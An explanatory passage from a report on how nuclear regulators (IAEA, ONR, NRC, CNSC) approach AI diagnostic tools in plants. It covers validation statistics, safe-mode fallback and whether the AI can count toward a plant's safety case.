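| NRC gap assessment (Nuclear Engineering International) | No, it is research for the NRC | Detect unusual inputs and outputs | Stop errors from spreading | Consider handover switches |

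The IAEA report comes closest to the scheme in the running example. It suggests that an AI system that detects a decline in its own performance could alert the operators and switch to a safe mode. It does not specify how large a decline should trigger this response or how the system should return to normal.

They also recommend running a new AI system alongside the existing method for a time and keeping the existing method's answer as the official one. A plant could run the advisory tool for a year without showing its diagnoses to the crew. With two shifts a day, this would give about 3.2 million results from mostly normal operation, which is plenty to measure false diagnoses and how they cluster. With six abnormal events a year, the trial would provide very little evidence of whether the tool diagnoses real faults correctly.

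In the RegLab exercise, participants agreed that an explanation from the AI is not enough when a failure could seriously affect safety. They wanted AI systems to give quantified reasons that others can audit. In the running example, a logged thermometer difference of 10 °C against a limit of 5 °C is easy to audit, while a plant diagram that colours the systems with the most influence on the model's answer is much harder. Participants treated defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) as the foundation and saw good data as critical to any safety case. They recommended working groups to write guidance on testing AI, setting practical limits on its use and managing the remaining risk.

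The ONR sandbox considered two uses of AI, neither of them in a control room. One would look for defects in X-ray images of welds, and the other would help to sort and characterise nuclear waste. ONR found no fundamental reason these designs would be incompatible with UK regulation, though each company would still have to make its own safety case.

The weld project aims to detect 90 per cent of serious defects, with 95 per cent confidence. By the formula used earlier for a run of successes, a test with 29 defects and no misses would be enough to show this. Showing the same for each of the tool's 20 conditions would take 580 cases. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The proposed sampling of "no abnormal condition" results is similar, but a radiographer can go back to a weld image later, whereas the crew may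 have only minutes.

In the waste project, AI looks for certain items, and a conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of those it picks out. The AI currently finds about 80 per cent of the items, and the detector would not by itself reveal the ones it missed. Similarly, a fallback log would not by itself reveal the cases in which the tool should have fallen back but did not.

ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them if experience shows they are unnecessarily burdensome. For the advisory tool, this could mean starting with tight thresholds and accepting more false fallbacks in the first year. The companies would also have to show that an AI system keeps meeting its requirements after installation. ONR does not think every change calls for complete revalidation, but it wants plants to have a method for deciding how much of the validation to repeat.

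The NRC assessment covered more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with NRC regulations, and found potential gaps in 71. The largest group of gaps concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, because the guides were written assuming that people do this work. A shift test that only checks the advisory tool should not conflict with the guides, but a tool that took over the crew's channel checks might.

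An NRC working group then considered nine options for addressing the gaps, listed in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The group preferred various kinds of guidance, including one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on general AI standards and making no change. Dennis also notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete, and recommends early meetings.

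This approach had not changed much by late 2026. On a page updated in November, the NRC still says its framework is generally sufficient but that some areas may need clarification. The NRC looks at how plants use AI in activities it already oversees, rather than regulating AI as a separate technology. It discussed technical and regulatory questions about AI at a public NRC workshop in September 2026. As of April 2026, according to ONR, the IAEA was preparing a further document on the safety and security of nuclear AI. Plants in the EU may also have to meet the AI Act's logging duties.

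### Should the AI itself count towards safety?

In a nuclear safety analysis, "taking credit" for a system means counting on it to work. Regulators disagree more about how soon AI could receive such credit, and for what purposes, than about whether it ever could.

The cautious view is that safety should rest on the conventional systems around the AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance. Any assurance might therefore have to come from the design of the whole system. In the running example, the case for safety would depend on the reactor protection system, the entry-condition check and the crew's own displays, and designers would assume that the AI could give any of its 21 answers at any time.

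This view has a drawback. If the safety case gives no credit for the AI's performance, the plant cannot make Adelard's third claim, which depends on the AI reducing other risks. Even a tool that raised crews' success rate from 80 to 94 per cent would add nothing to the safety case. The plant also still relies on the AI's judgement whenever two conditions both pass the conventional checks.

Regulators and the IAEA's experts offer some support for giving credit to the AI itself. ONR considers a model with one fixed task easier to validate than a general one, because people can check its answers more easily. The IAEA's experts describe starting an AI system on recommendations and gradually giving it more responsibility if it performs well. The three regulators also accept that engineers may in time develop ways to verify AI for uses where failure would have serious consequences.

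A single plant would take too long to earn this credit from operating experience. Showing a misdiagnosis rate below 1 per cent takes 299 events without an error, or about 50 years at six events a year. Fifty similar plants could collect that many in a year, but only if they all used the same version of the model. They would then share its weaknesses and could all fail in the same way, which the regulators warn about. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulators, and there are doubts about how well those match the plant.

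Crediting the tool in the plant's safety analysis would also make fallback more dangerous. Suppose the analysis assumes that the crew always has the tool's checked and accepted diagnosis 90 seconds after the alarm. The crew then needs 180 seconds to act, or 270 seconds in total, so the plant might rely on the crew to handle an event that allows only 300. If the tool goes into safe mode, the crew needs 510 seconds even if it starts its own diagnosis at once. The plant would then need a backup tool, or a limit on how long it may operate without a working tool, as it has for other equipment that its safety analysis relies on.

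The fallback scheme in the running example is acceptable because the crew has enough time without the tool. A plant can count the tool's benefits when deciding whether to install it, but should not use them to justify giving the crew less time, fewer people or less training in unaided diagnosis.
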